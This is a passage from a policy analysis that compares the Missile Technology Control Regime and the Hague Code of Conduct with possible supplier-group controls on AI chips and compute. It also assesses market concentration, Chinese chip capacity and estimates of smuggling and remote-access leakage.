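The United States also imposes sanctions of its own. Alberque and Wright mention those it placed on India's GSLV satellite launcher, long before India became a partner, but India built the rocket anyway. Washington has also been reluctant to impose sanctions over dual-use exports, according to a paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, a panel that reported to Congress in 1998. The paper added that founding members, including the United States, faced commercial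 pressure to sell such technology themselves.

Rewards may have mattered more than punishments. Karp writes that joining brought governments better relations with the West, made it easier for them to import advanced technology, and let them expand their sales of less sensitive goods. These benefits came from individual governments rather than the MTCR itself, often through separate bargains with Washington.

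### Programmes that stopped

Supporters of the MTCR often cite Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq developed together until 1989, two years after the G7 announced the regime. Davenport and Kim (2021), in *Missile Proliferation Poses Global Risk*, mention it along with programmes in Brazil and South Africa that observers credit the regime with slowing. The regime could plausibly have had this effect, because Iraq was getting rocket technology from Europe and a joint refusal by European suppliers would have hindered its work. But Alberque and Wright credit diplomatic and economic pressure and incentives as well as the regime. Iraq's part in any such project would probably have ended in 1991 anyway, when it lost the Gulf War and the United Nations ordered it to disarm.

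Brazil joined the MTCR in 1995, after it had won access to American technical help for its space launch programme. Karp argues that Brazil and other countries gave up long-range missiles because of the principle of missile non-proliferation. He rejects the idea that they couldn't build them, since several went on developing space launchers. But the bargains he describes suggest that they gave up the missiles because they got something in return.

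The MTCR had even less to do with South Korea's missile limits, which were set and later lifted through its alliance with the United States. The United States first limited South Korea's missiles in 1979, eight years before the regime existed, to a range of 180 km with a 500 kg payload. The two governments later raised the range to 300 km, in 1997 according to Karako and in 2001, when South Korea joined the MTCR, according to Davenport and Kim. Under pressure from North Korea's growing arsenal, they raised it again to 800 km in 2012 and dropped all limits in 2021. South Korea remained a partner throughout these last changes because the MTCR doesn't restrict what its members build for themselves.

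Alberque and Wright also count among the successes the missiles that former Warsaw Pact states gave up, though those states wanted to join NATO and the European Union. An Arms Control Association essay is more critical of the usual list of successes, which also includes Libya, South Africa and Taiwan. It calls the regime's achievements against missiles for weapons of mass destruction "minimal at best and dubious at worst".

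Karp concedes that the end of the Cold War and the decline of wars between states played major roles. Both happened in the regime's first years, when many governments were losing their reasons to pay for large missile forces, so individual cases can't isolate the regime's effect. The regime plausibly contributed, because refusals to supply missile technology made programmes slower and more expensive, which gave pressure and bargaining more time to work.

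The overall change was large, whatever caused it. Karp estimates that about a dozen countries were actively considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s, but names only four candidates in 2012: Iran, North Korea, India and Pakistan. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, likewise argues that governments have suppressed the spread of missiles for weapons of mass destruction "to a remarkable degree".

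### Programmes that went on

Two of those four candidates, North Korea and Iran, began their rocket programmes before the MTCR existed. By the account experts long accepted, North Korea acquired Scud technology through Egypt around 1980 and developed it into larger missiles, which it sold to Iran, Pakistan and others. Scud technology became the hardest part of the problem, but the MTCR's negotiators had given up on controlling the Scud before they announced the regime, because about a dozen countries already owned it.

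North Korea's missile exports fell sharply after the early 1990s. Joshua Pollack, an analyst whose work Karp cites, thinks export controls and the naval and customs cooperation that supports them helped reduce the exports, but that a shortage of buyers mattered more.

Pakistan got M-11 missiles from China in 1992 and 1993, around the time that China agreed to follow the MTCR guidelines. Pakistan also got Nodong missiles from North Korea. It wanted missiles because India was developing its own.

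In 2012 experts disagreed about whether Iran still needed foreign suppliers. American diplomatic cables contained allegations that Chinese-made graphite vanes, which steer a rocket by deflecting its exhaust, were reaching Iran through North Korea as late as 2010. The analyst Uzi Rubin argued that export controls could no longer stop Iran's missile industry and that imports only sped up its progress. Later events support his view. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in four days, according to figures in the Foundation for Strategic Research's newsletter.

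Russia, an MTCR partner, has also begun buying weapons from two of the regime's main targets, Iran and North Korea. Brockmann reports in *Arms control, non-proliferation and use of missiles*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, that Russia has imported large numbers of attack drones from Iran and builds more with Iranian help. North Korea has sent it short-range ballistic missiles, which Russian forces began firing at Ukraine in December 2023. Karako writes that when former targets become suppliers, "the game may be up". Russia's purchases from North Korea also violated a UN arms embargo, which suggests that making the MTCR's political commitment legally binding would not have stopped them.

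Karp points out that the regime's success left it with the hardest cases, because countries that valued trade and good relations with the West gave way and those that remained had no interest in either. Mistry is more pessimistic, concluding in *Beyond the MTCR* that the MTCR and the Code may weaken a state's determination for a time but can't prevent it from building missiles in the end. Karp thinks delaying the determined states was still worthwhile because it gave neighbouring countries time to adjust.

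### What the counts and statistics can show

Brockmann and Héau, in *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, another SIPRI Yearbook chapter, count 34 states with ballistic missiles in 2002 and at least 27 in 2022. The number of missile types deployed rose significantly over the same period. Many states retired old Soviet missiles, while a few with large programmes added new ones.

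A drop of seven does not mean that seven refusals worked. Suppose ten states scrap their worn-out Scuds and three others build modern missiles. The count falls from 34 to 27, even though there are three new missile producers. If export controls also stop five states that had no missiles in 2002 from ever getting them, this success doesn't lower the count.

The 2002 starting date is also wrong for the MTCR, which was already fifteen years old. Both arrangements were in force for the whole period, so the count can't separate their effects. Brockmann and Héau themselves say it is not an adequate measure of the Code's success.

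Meanwhile, cruise missiles spread from three states in 2002 to at least 25 in 2022. Alberque and Wright give the figure of three for 1987, so the starting date is uncertain, though the increase is clear. The MTCR, unlike the Code, covers these missiles, which suggests that coverage alone achieved little. Karp explains that the technology became simpler, that it is related to many civilian aviation technologies, and that leading MTCR members made cruise missiles respectable by using them in war.

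Refusals may also have changed how countries get missiles. Maitre and Meyzonnade (2022) write in *The HCoC at Twenty* that transfers of missiles able to carry weapons of mass destruction have declined, partly because of tighter controls, and that the decline gave countries more reason to manufacture their own. The same could happen with AI chips, and a supplier group would then look successful in the trade figures for years before it became clear that the countries it refused were making their own.

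Statistical studies of many countries can be more informative than a simple count, but there are few of them. In *Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, Barkley (2008) used data on 119 countries from 1967 to 1997 to study what made a country more likely to acquire ballistic missiles. The probability rose with the number of neighbours that already had them. It also rose with surface-to-air missiles, because ballistic missiles could get past a rival's air defences and a state with good defences of its own had less to fear from retaliation. The international norms that grew out of the MTCR lowered the probability, but not enough to offset the effect of neighbours with ballistic missiles.

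Barkley's result supports a modest effect, and it fits the cases of Pakistan and South Korea, where a rival across the border mattered more than any supplier's policy. However, the MTCR existed in only eleven of the study's thirty-one years, and the Soviet Union collapsed in the middle of those eleven, so it is hard to separate the regime's influence from that of the new political climate.

Early, Fahrenkopf and colleagues (2022), in *Climbing the Ladder*, studied land-attack cruise missiles between 1991 and 2015. They modeled which countries had these missiles, then how advanced those countries' arsenals were. Among countries that had them, MTCR members had more advanced arsenals than non-members, after controlling for factors such as external threats and technical expertise.

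The MTCR may simply have admitted countries that were already good at making missiles. Membership may also have helped them directly, since Alberque and Wright complain that members trade among themselves and seek special exemptions. Either way, the MTCR has not held back its own members, and some outsiders call it a cartel for that reason. An AI supplier group whose members kept building larger models while refusing chips to others would face the same accusation.

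### Declarations under the Hague Code

The Code's promises are mostly about paperwork. In 2005 only about a third of subscribers filed the annual declaration, according to Maitre and Meyzonnade. The nil form, which subscribers introduced in 2004, and an easier website raised the share to more than two thirds a few years later. At two thirds, about 97 of today's 145 subscribers would file.

Maitre and Meyzonnade, who write for a project that the European Union funds to support the Code, call the filing rate of states with missiles or space launchers "perfectly satisfactory". Outsiders can't check this claim because, as Brockmann and Héau note, the filing rates for declarations and launch notices are not public. There is therefore no yearly count of notices to compare with the number of launches.

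About half of the subscribers attend the annual meeting. NTI's *Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCOC)* lists 67 delegations in 2014 and 63 in 2015, and 74 registered in May 2026. More states vote for the UN General Assembly's resolution on the Code. Support rose from 161 states in 2004 to a peak of 176 in 2020, but voting takes a government even less effort than submitting a blank form.

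The gaps in membership matter more than the missing forms. China, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea have not subscribed. By Brockmann's figures for 2023, subscribers included all 48 European states and 42 of 53 in Africa, but only 3 of 15 in the Middle East. Coverage was thinnest in a region where states and armed groups were firing missiles at one another and where, on Barkley's evidence, a neighbour's missiles are a country's strongest reason to want its own.

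### What happened when notices stopped

Russia began sending launch notices through the Code in 2004 and stopped on 1 January 2008. According to Arms Control Today's *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices*, Russia said it stopped because other subscribers had rejected its proposal to make the reporting duties more optional, which it said would attract countries such as China and India, and because some subscribers weren't sending notices themselves. The most important of these was the United States, which had sent none since the Code began. It had promised to start once a joint early-warning centre opened in Russia, but disputes over tax and liability had delayed the centre for years.

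The suspension mainly affected other countries, because the two powers kept warning each other of long-range missile launches under their own 1988 agreement. Foreign officials expected France, Japan, Norway, Ukraine and Britain to continue sending notices, but feared that the absence of the two largest missile powers would discourage new members.

In May 2010 the United States told the other subscribers that it would start giving notice of commercial and NASA space launches and of most tests of its intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches* quotes a senior diplomat who expected Russia to resume its own notices. Russia had complained, withdrawn its cooperation, and got what it wanted after about two years. This is some evidence that reciprocity can lead states to share information without the threat of penalties. But Washington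 and Moscow had signed a new nuclear arms treaty a month earlier, and the American note was part of an effort to build on it.

The exchange of notices has since continued through a much worse quarrel. At the annual meeting in May 2022, Western states denounced Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Russia accused Ukraine in return, and delegations walked out. The meeting ended a day early because the subscribers could not agree whether their public statement should mention the invasion. In 2023 they again failed to agree on a statement, and one state, probably Russia, blocked even a summary by the chair. But states kept exchanging notices in both years, and Russia remains a subscriber. Governments evidently found the notices useful enough, or easy enough, to continue while they were arming opposite sides in a war.

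China's submarine missile test of July 2026 showed how far the practice of giving notice extends beyond the Code's subscribers. China temporarily closed sea and air space around the test area, and Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that they had received notice. The joint statement by governments at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 11 August called on all relevant countries to join an arrangement for notifying affected states, and mentioned the Code as one possibility. Apart from the 24-hour deadline, the details it called for in each notice closely follow those the Code already requires of subscribers.

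China's ambassador rejected the statement as "political", according to the Foundation for Strategic Research. He said that China had given notice voluntarily in the past but was not bound by that practice or by the Code, and he criticised the American record on notices. The signatories could use the Code as their standard, but they could not make a non-signatory follow it.

China must regularly notify Russia of launches under an agreement they signed in 2009 and renewed in 2020. India and Pakistan have had a similar agreement since 2005. In these pairs, as in the American-Russian one, each side has its own reasons to want the other's warnings and can stop sending its own if they cease. Advance notice of large AI training runs might likewise work first between two rival powers, well before 145 countries agreed on a form for it.

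### The United States loosens its own rule

The MTCR's strong presumption of denial covers large drones as well as missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes how the United States has been trying to change this since 2017, when it presented a paper to the other partners. It made a formal proposal in 2018 and revised it repeatedly to meet objections, but did not win consensus. In July 2020 the first Trump administration acted alone and began treating large drones that fly no faster than 800 km per hour as Category II goods, which removed the strong presumption of denial for them. The Biden administration kept the policy.

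In January 2025 the Biden administration also gave officials more discretion to approve sales of Category I missiles and drones to certain partners, case by case. It kept the presumption of denial in principle and did not extend the discretion to production facilities. On 15 September 2025 the State Department of the second Trump administration announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. This removes the presumption for drones but keeps it for missiles. Neither change altered the MTCR's text or required other partners to agree, since each government judges its own licences.

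Supporters of drone sales argue that refusing to sell no longer stops anyone from getting drones. Karako writes that the restrictions encouraged drone industries in Turkey, South Korea and Israel and opened the market to China, which sells without the conditions on use that Washington imposes. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine was flying Turkish drones rather than American ones. The Hudson Institute's *Modernizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* calls the regime "fatally flawed" in its present form and argues that its drone rules distract governments from the more serious spread of cruise missiles. Critics of drone sales have long feared that buyers would convert drones into cruise missiles, but studies by the RAND research organisation in 2014 and 2018 played down that risk.

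The case for looser rules is strongest where buyers can get the same good elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that China and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is an MTCR partner, have exported drones in the most restricted category. The case is weaker as an explanation of how the competition arose, because Turkey and South Korea, which also compete, are MTCR partners. Earlier American sales would not necessarily have kept Chinese drones out either, since some buyers would have wanted a cheaper product or one without conditions.

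Opponents worry mainly about precedent. Van Diepen warned in a 2018 speech that if the partners relaxed the rules for drones because armies now use them in ordinary warfare, they could later use the same reasoning for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. Karako's paper largely supports Van Diepen's warning. It describes the September change as "wholly insufficient" and recommends a presumption of approval when close allies want to buy or build long-range missiles. Members of Congress have introduced a bill to remove the presumption of denial for NATO members and certain other allies.

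In 2021, Alberque and Wright already foresaw a wider retreat. They expected members' waivers and reinterpretations to erode the presumption of denial, which they consider the core of the regime, while suppliers outside the regime sold restricted goods to any interested buyer. Brockmann and colleagues write that the American reinterpretation of 2020 caused controversy and hurt the regime's legitimacy. Other partners may reasonably ask why they should refuse orders when the group's most powerful member has reinterpreted the rule for itself.

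After the change, American drone exports still need a licence, officials still weigh the risk of proliferation, and the government monitors how buyers use the most sensitive equipment. But the presumption of denial had made refusal of Category I exports nearly automatic. Without it, officials decide each sale case by case, and the exporter, the buyer and American diplomats who want a closer partnership can all argue for approval.

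Karako attributes the regime's early success mainly to the market. The United States and its allies had such a lead in the technology that buyers had few good alternatives when they jointly refused to sell. They lost that lead in drones, and American administrations of both parties stopped defending the rule.

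## How concentrated the supply of AI compute is

Today's AI compute market is much like the one Karako credits for the MTCR's early success, and in some parts it is even more concentrated. But concentration, the share of sales held by the largest firms, doesn't by itself let governments decide who gets the goods. That control requires a government to have the legal power to stop those firms from filling an order, and to be willing to use that power.

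The Dutch company ASML dominates the markets for two kinds of lithography machine, which print circuits onto silicon wafers, but the Dutch government has closed one of those markets to China and left the other partly open. According to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), only ASML has developed commercial extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most precise kind, and it has 98.7 percent of the market for immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before. No EUV machine has entered China since 2019, when the United States pushed the Dutch government to block a sale. Yet China imported about 180 DUV machines of all types between 2021 and 2024, and Chinese factories can still buy one immersion model under Dutch controls. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, is intended to stop those sales. China accounted for about 16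 percent of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

A government may also be willing to stop a sale but fail to notice it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, writes that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, got around American controls in 2024 by buying roughly $500 million of wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another company, Sophgo.

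### From lithography machines to the cloud

An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. Low and colleagues use ASML's own history to estimate how long a Chinese rival would need. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, and chipmakers began commercial production with them in 2019. The forecast puts Chinese EUV machines in large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s. It puts Chinese immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips in the mid-2030s. (The industry names chip generations in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer and denser chip.)

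Others expect faster progress. TrendForce (2025) summarises a Reuters report that China finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, using parts from older ASML systems. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wants working chips from it by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. If the Chinese machine took thirteen years to reach commercial production, as ASML's did, it would get there in 2038. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have fully home-made DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines. Jo (2026) reports that South Korean specialists doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. These forecasts are partly compatible, because a machine that prints a few working chips may still be many years from running in a factory.

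The forecast for DUV machines may be too slow. In July 2026 The Straits Times reported, from a single source, that China had begun mass-producing immersion machines and planned to deliver them to major chipmakers that year. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML. Five machines won't change China's chip supply much, but they make Patel's date of 2030 more plausible for this older generation of machines.

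In manufacturing, TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, including simple, older chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). At the newest generation, TSMC competes with Intel and Samsung, which both brought 2 nm devices to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). A chip designer could therefore move some orders elsewhere, but not quickly. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that supply chains cannot keep up with demand and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Taiwan's government has the most direct power over TSMC, but the United States also has a good deal because its export rules cover many foreign chips made with American technology.

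Only three companies make large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung had 50 and 33 percent of the market, and the American firm Micron had 18 percent (SamMobile, 2026). Samsung had only 15 percent a year earlier, so shares can shift quickly among firms that already know how to make HBM. Entering the market is harder. China's CXMT raised its share of ordinary memory from 4 to 10 percent over the same year (Counterpoint Research, *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*), but no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

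Analysts often compare AI chips by converting them into equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100s, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5 percent of the total, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. The four American firms together had about 97 percent. Shipments of Google's chips have since doubled in a single quarter, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

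Cloud capacity is slightly less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All five are American, although host countries also have legal power over the companies' data centres abroad. A rival needs chips, electricity and buildings, and while chips are scarce, its chip supply limits how fast it can grow. Control is weakest for cloud capacity because renting out a chip doesn't move it across a border.

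The table applies these shares to the earlier ten-supplier example. The fourth column shows the factor by which suppliers outside the group would have to multiply their output to replace everything the group refused to sell.

| Layer | Leading firms and share | Governments that must agree | Growth outsiders would need | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | Netherlands | No outsider sells any | Late 2030s for China |
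| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, 98.7% | Netherlands | 77-fold | 2030 to mid-2030s for China |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC, 72.5% | Taiwan | 3.6-fold | Years, even for Samsung and Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, 83% | South Korea | About sixfold | Around 2030 for Chinese volume |
| AI chip design | Four American firms, 97% | United States | 34-fold | Huawei three to four years behind until at least 2030 |
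| Cloud capacity | Five American firms, 71% | United States | 3.4-fold | As fast as chips arrive |

### How few governments must agree

The governments of the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea therefore have direct power over the leading firms at every layer. A group of these four could meet more often than the MTCR's 35 partners and change its list more quickly, although Taiwan would be an awkward member because most governments don't recognise it as a state.

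The four would not all have to refuse the same thing. The United States can refuse to supply finished chips, but a refused buyer may then try to make its own. To do that, it needs both memory and a factory with suitable lithography machines, so a firm refusal of either holds it back. Memory supply limits Huawei's chips whether TSMC or a Chinese factory makes the processors. The governments of South Korea and the United States, where all three large HBM suppliers are based, could together have cut off nearly all the HBM that Huawei could buy in 2026. But this power won't last as long as the power over lithography, since Chinese memory makers are catching up faster than Chinese lithography firms.

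The 34-fold figure for AI chips is misleading in one respect, because it measures how much Huawei would need to grow to replace American chips for the whole world, while only one country is refused them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. A tenth of the shipments in the last quarter of 2025 would be about 450,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei shipped 132,000, so it would need to grow about 3.4-fold to supply that amount by itself. However, the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a year later Huawei would need to have grown about 8.5-fold to supply the same tenth.

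The number of governments a supplier group needs also depends on how engineers make chips. Huawei plans to get round its lack of EUV machines by stacking layers of processor circuitry, and expects its first AI chip of this kind in 2030. Epoch AI's study of Huawei lists the equipment that stacking requires. Much of it comes from Besi in the Netherlands, EV Group in Austria, SUSS MicroTec in Germany and Disco in Japan, and most of it falls outside export controls. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. To close this route as well, the group would need Austria, Germany and Japan, bringing the total to seven governments.

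One step in stacking already gives a reason for a no-undercut rule. American controls cover the etching machines Lam Research sells for that step, but not those of its Japanese competitor, Tokyo Electron.

### What China can make for itself

Export-control officials use the term "foreign availability" for how easily a refused buyer can find an equivalent outside the group. For AI chips, the main outside supplier is Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects the same output. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, its output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total, and at most 6 percent within Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

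Memory explains most of the shortfall. Half of the 1.5 million chips use ordinary memory, which is slower but available from Chinese firms. Another 430,000 use HBM that Huawei stockpiled before American controls took effect or that smugglers later brought in. Only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM, and the remaining 80,000 use smuggled memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The estimate of 240,000 may be high, because Downing reported that no Chinese firm had HBM in volume by late November. Huawei was shipping its own HBM at that point without naming the manufacturer.

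Other estimates of output differ, partly because they count different things. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026 and as many as 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each 910C contains two, so 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 such chips. Epoch AI's later figure is nearly twice that, perhaps largely because it includes 750,000 chips of a newer type that uses ordinary memory.

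Analysts have also disagreed about the factories. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 a month, so SemiAnalysis concluded that SMIC would no longer limit Huawei's production. This fits Epoch AI's view that memory is the tighter limit. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC still gets far fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC, and cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip. TSMC takes about three months for a similar generation.

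The quality gap is as large as the gap in numbers. Huawei's best chip of 2026 does about half as much arithmetic as an H100. It costs an assumed $20,000, against about $40,000 for Nvidia's newer B300, but the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting far more chips, up to 8,192 in its latest system, although they cannot all exchange data at full speed at the same time. Software is also a weakness. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers there to help, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

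At an event in September 2026, Huawei moved the launch of its next Ascend training chip, the 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply cannot keep up with demand. The earlier launch would shorten a lag of three to four years by nine months, but it would not ease the memory constraint.

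On Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but it is about as much compute as all AI developers and cloud companies had in January 2026. The total then was just over 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A supplier group could therefore still keep China well behind the frontier in 2030, but it would probably have failed by then if it wanted to keep China from any capability that developers reached with the compute of early 2026.

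### How AI chips differ from missile parts

Few civilian companies have a use for a rocket stage, so refusing to export one affects few customers, but AI chips have an enormous civilian market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimated in March 2026 that the company would sell at least $1 trillion of its two latest generations of chips, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served ordinary cloud customers and systems that recommend videos, posts and products. A blanket presumption of denial like the one for Category I missiles would therefore mostly block sales to harmless buyers. A supplier group for chips would have to distinguish between buyers by who they are and how much they buy.

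AI chips also go out of date much faster than missile technology. North Korea was still building on Scud technology decades after acquiring it, while the H100 had fallen below a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026, little more than three years after it first shipped. A buyer that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying, so suppliers get a new chance to refuse with each generation. Stockpiles also lose value. If industry sales of compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a stockpile equal to one quarter's sales would be worth about 6 percent of a quarter's sales three years later. But any fixed performance threshold the suppliers set goes out of date just as fast.

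Chip sales also pay for research and factories. Nvidia's three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new plants through 2030. A supplier that loses a large market has less to spend on its next product, while its competitor in that market has more. Missile exporters could make a similar argument, but it was weaker because governments paid for most missile development.

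Chip companies therefore have strong reasons to press their governments for permission to sell, and Huang has publicly argued against American export controls. Commercial pressure also affected the MTCR, but it is probably stronger for AI chips, because a single company can account for most of a country's exports in the sector.

The missile buyers who were refused wanted the goods, but China's government does not always want American chips. Nvidia had made about 250,000 of its H200 chips for Chinese customers by early March 2026. According to IFP, it reportedly halted production because it was waiting for China to approve the imports. It restarted after China approved them later that month. Beijing has an interest in reserving part of the market for Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that analysts already expect these firms to meet 90 percent of Chinese demand (*China's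 homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

### Whether non-proliferation is the wrong model

These differences support the argument that governments should not treat AI as a proliferation problem at all. Non-proliferation rules suit goods that few people legitimately need and that stay dangerous for decades. AI chips are general-purpose, more like electric motors than warheads. The amount that can be done with the same compute also keeps increasing, so a capability that only a few companies have this year may be cheap in three years. Refusing supply would then delay the spread of dangerous capabilities only briefly, while harming ordinary customers and giving the refused country a reason to build its own industry. On this view, governments should focus on defences that help no matter who has the technology, such as better computer security and screening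 of orders for dangerous biological materials.

Chips do have general uses, but this is a weaker objection to controls on quantity. A single chip can do little harm, unlike a complete missile, and frontier training needs many thousands, so rules can restrict large clusters and leave small buyers alone. The argument about delay is strongest where the danger begins at a fixed level of capability. The MTCR set such a level, and a state that can deliver a crude nuclear warhead over 300 km stays dangerous even if others build better missiles. Much of the case for chip controls instead concerns a lead over China, which can last as long as the suppliers keep improving. That lead only helps if someone uses the time, for example to patch vulnerable software before attackers have equally good models.

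The claim that refusals create competitors has some support. Maitre and Meyzonnade found a similar pattern with missiles, and Chinese AI developers now work more on Huawei's chips, which should help Huawei improve its software. However, China was paying for its own chip industry before the strictest controls, and its hesitation over the H200 suggests that it would protect Chinese firms even if Washington allowed every sale. Money also can't quickly buy an EUV machine or the skill to stack memory. American sales would probably slow Huawei somewhat by taking some of its customers, but would give Chinese developers better chips immediately.

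Chips are currently so scarce that sellers can find another buyer after a refusal, which weakens the industry's claim that refusals cost it revenue. When Nvidia paused production of the H200 for China, it used the capacity to make newer chips for American customers. CNAS argues that the shortage gives the United States "greater leverage and greater reason" to direct chips to their most valuable uses. If supply catches up with demand, refusals will mean lost sales again, and governments will face the kind of pressure that weakened the MTCR's rule on drones.

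## Keeping chips and rented compute from restricted users

When a government refuses to sell chips to a buyer, others who hold such chips may still supply them. Leakage is any way a restricted user gets the goods anyway, and the case for a small supplier group fails if leakage is large enough. The best evidence on AI chips comes from the American controls on China, which began in October 2022.

### Four routes around a refusal

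The crudest route is to smuggle chips into China, breaking export law by, for instance, lying about the final customer. China doesn't ban the sale of these chips, so dealers can advertise them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

In resale through third countries, a company in Singapore or Malaysia, say, buys servers in a sale that looks lawful, ostensibly for its own use, and then passes them on. In the largest American case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, which sent most of them on to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. These were still allegations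 when Epoch AI published its study in April 2026. Resold chips are usually smuggled across the last border, so estimates count resale and smuggling together.

With remote access, the chip never goes to China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 alert by the law firm Wiley, explains why this was legal for so long. In 2009 BIS, the US export-control agency, advised that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, and repeated the advice in 2014. Chinese companies used remote access on a large scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider to use 15,000 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100.

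The last route is to buy weaker chips that the rules allow. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes how Nvidia kept designing chips to fit just inside the limits. The first American rule restricted chips by a combination of arithmetic speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the banned A100 and H100 but had slower links. Washington banned those in October 2023, a year after the first rule. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington required a licence for them in April 2025. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running finished models, because that work depends heavily on memory speed.

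### How much gets through

Nobody has a count of smuggled or rented chips, so researchers estimate them. One of Epoch AI's two estimates of smuggling starts with evidence from outside China, namely indictments and press investigations into missing chips, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases. Its central assumption is that investigators detect about a quarter of the traffic, and the result depends on this more than on anything else. For example, 300,000 known chips would imply a total of 375,000 if investigators detect 80 percent of the traffic, and 3 million if they detect 10 percent.

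The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

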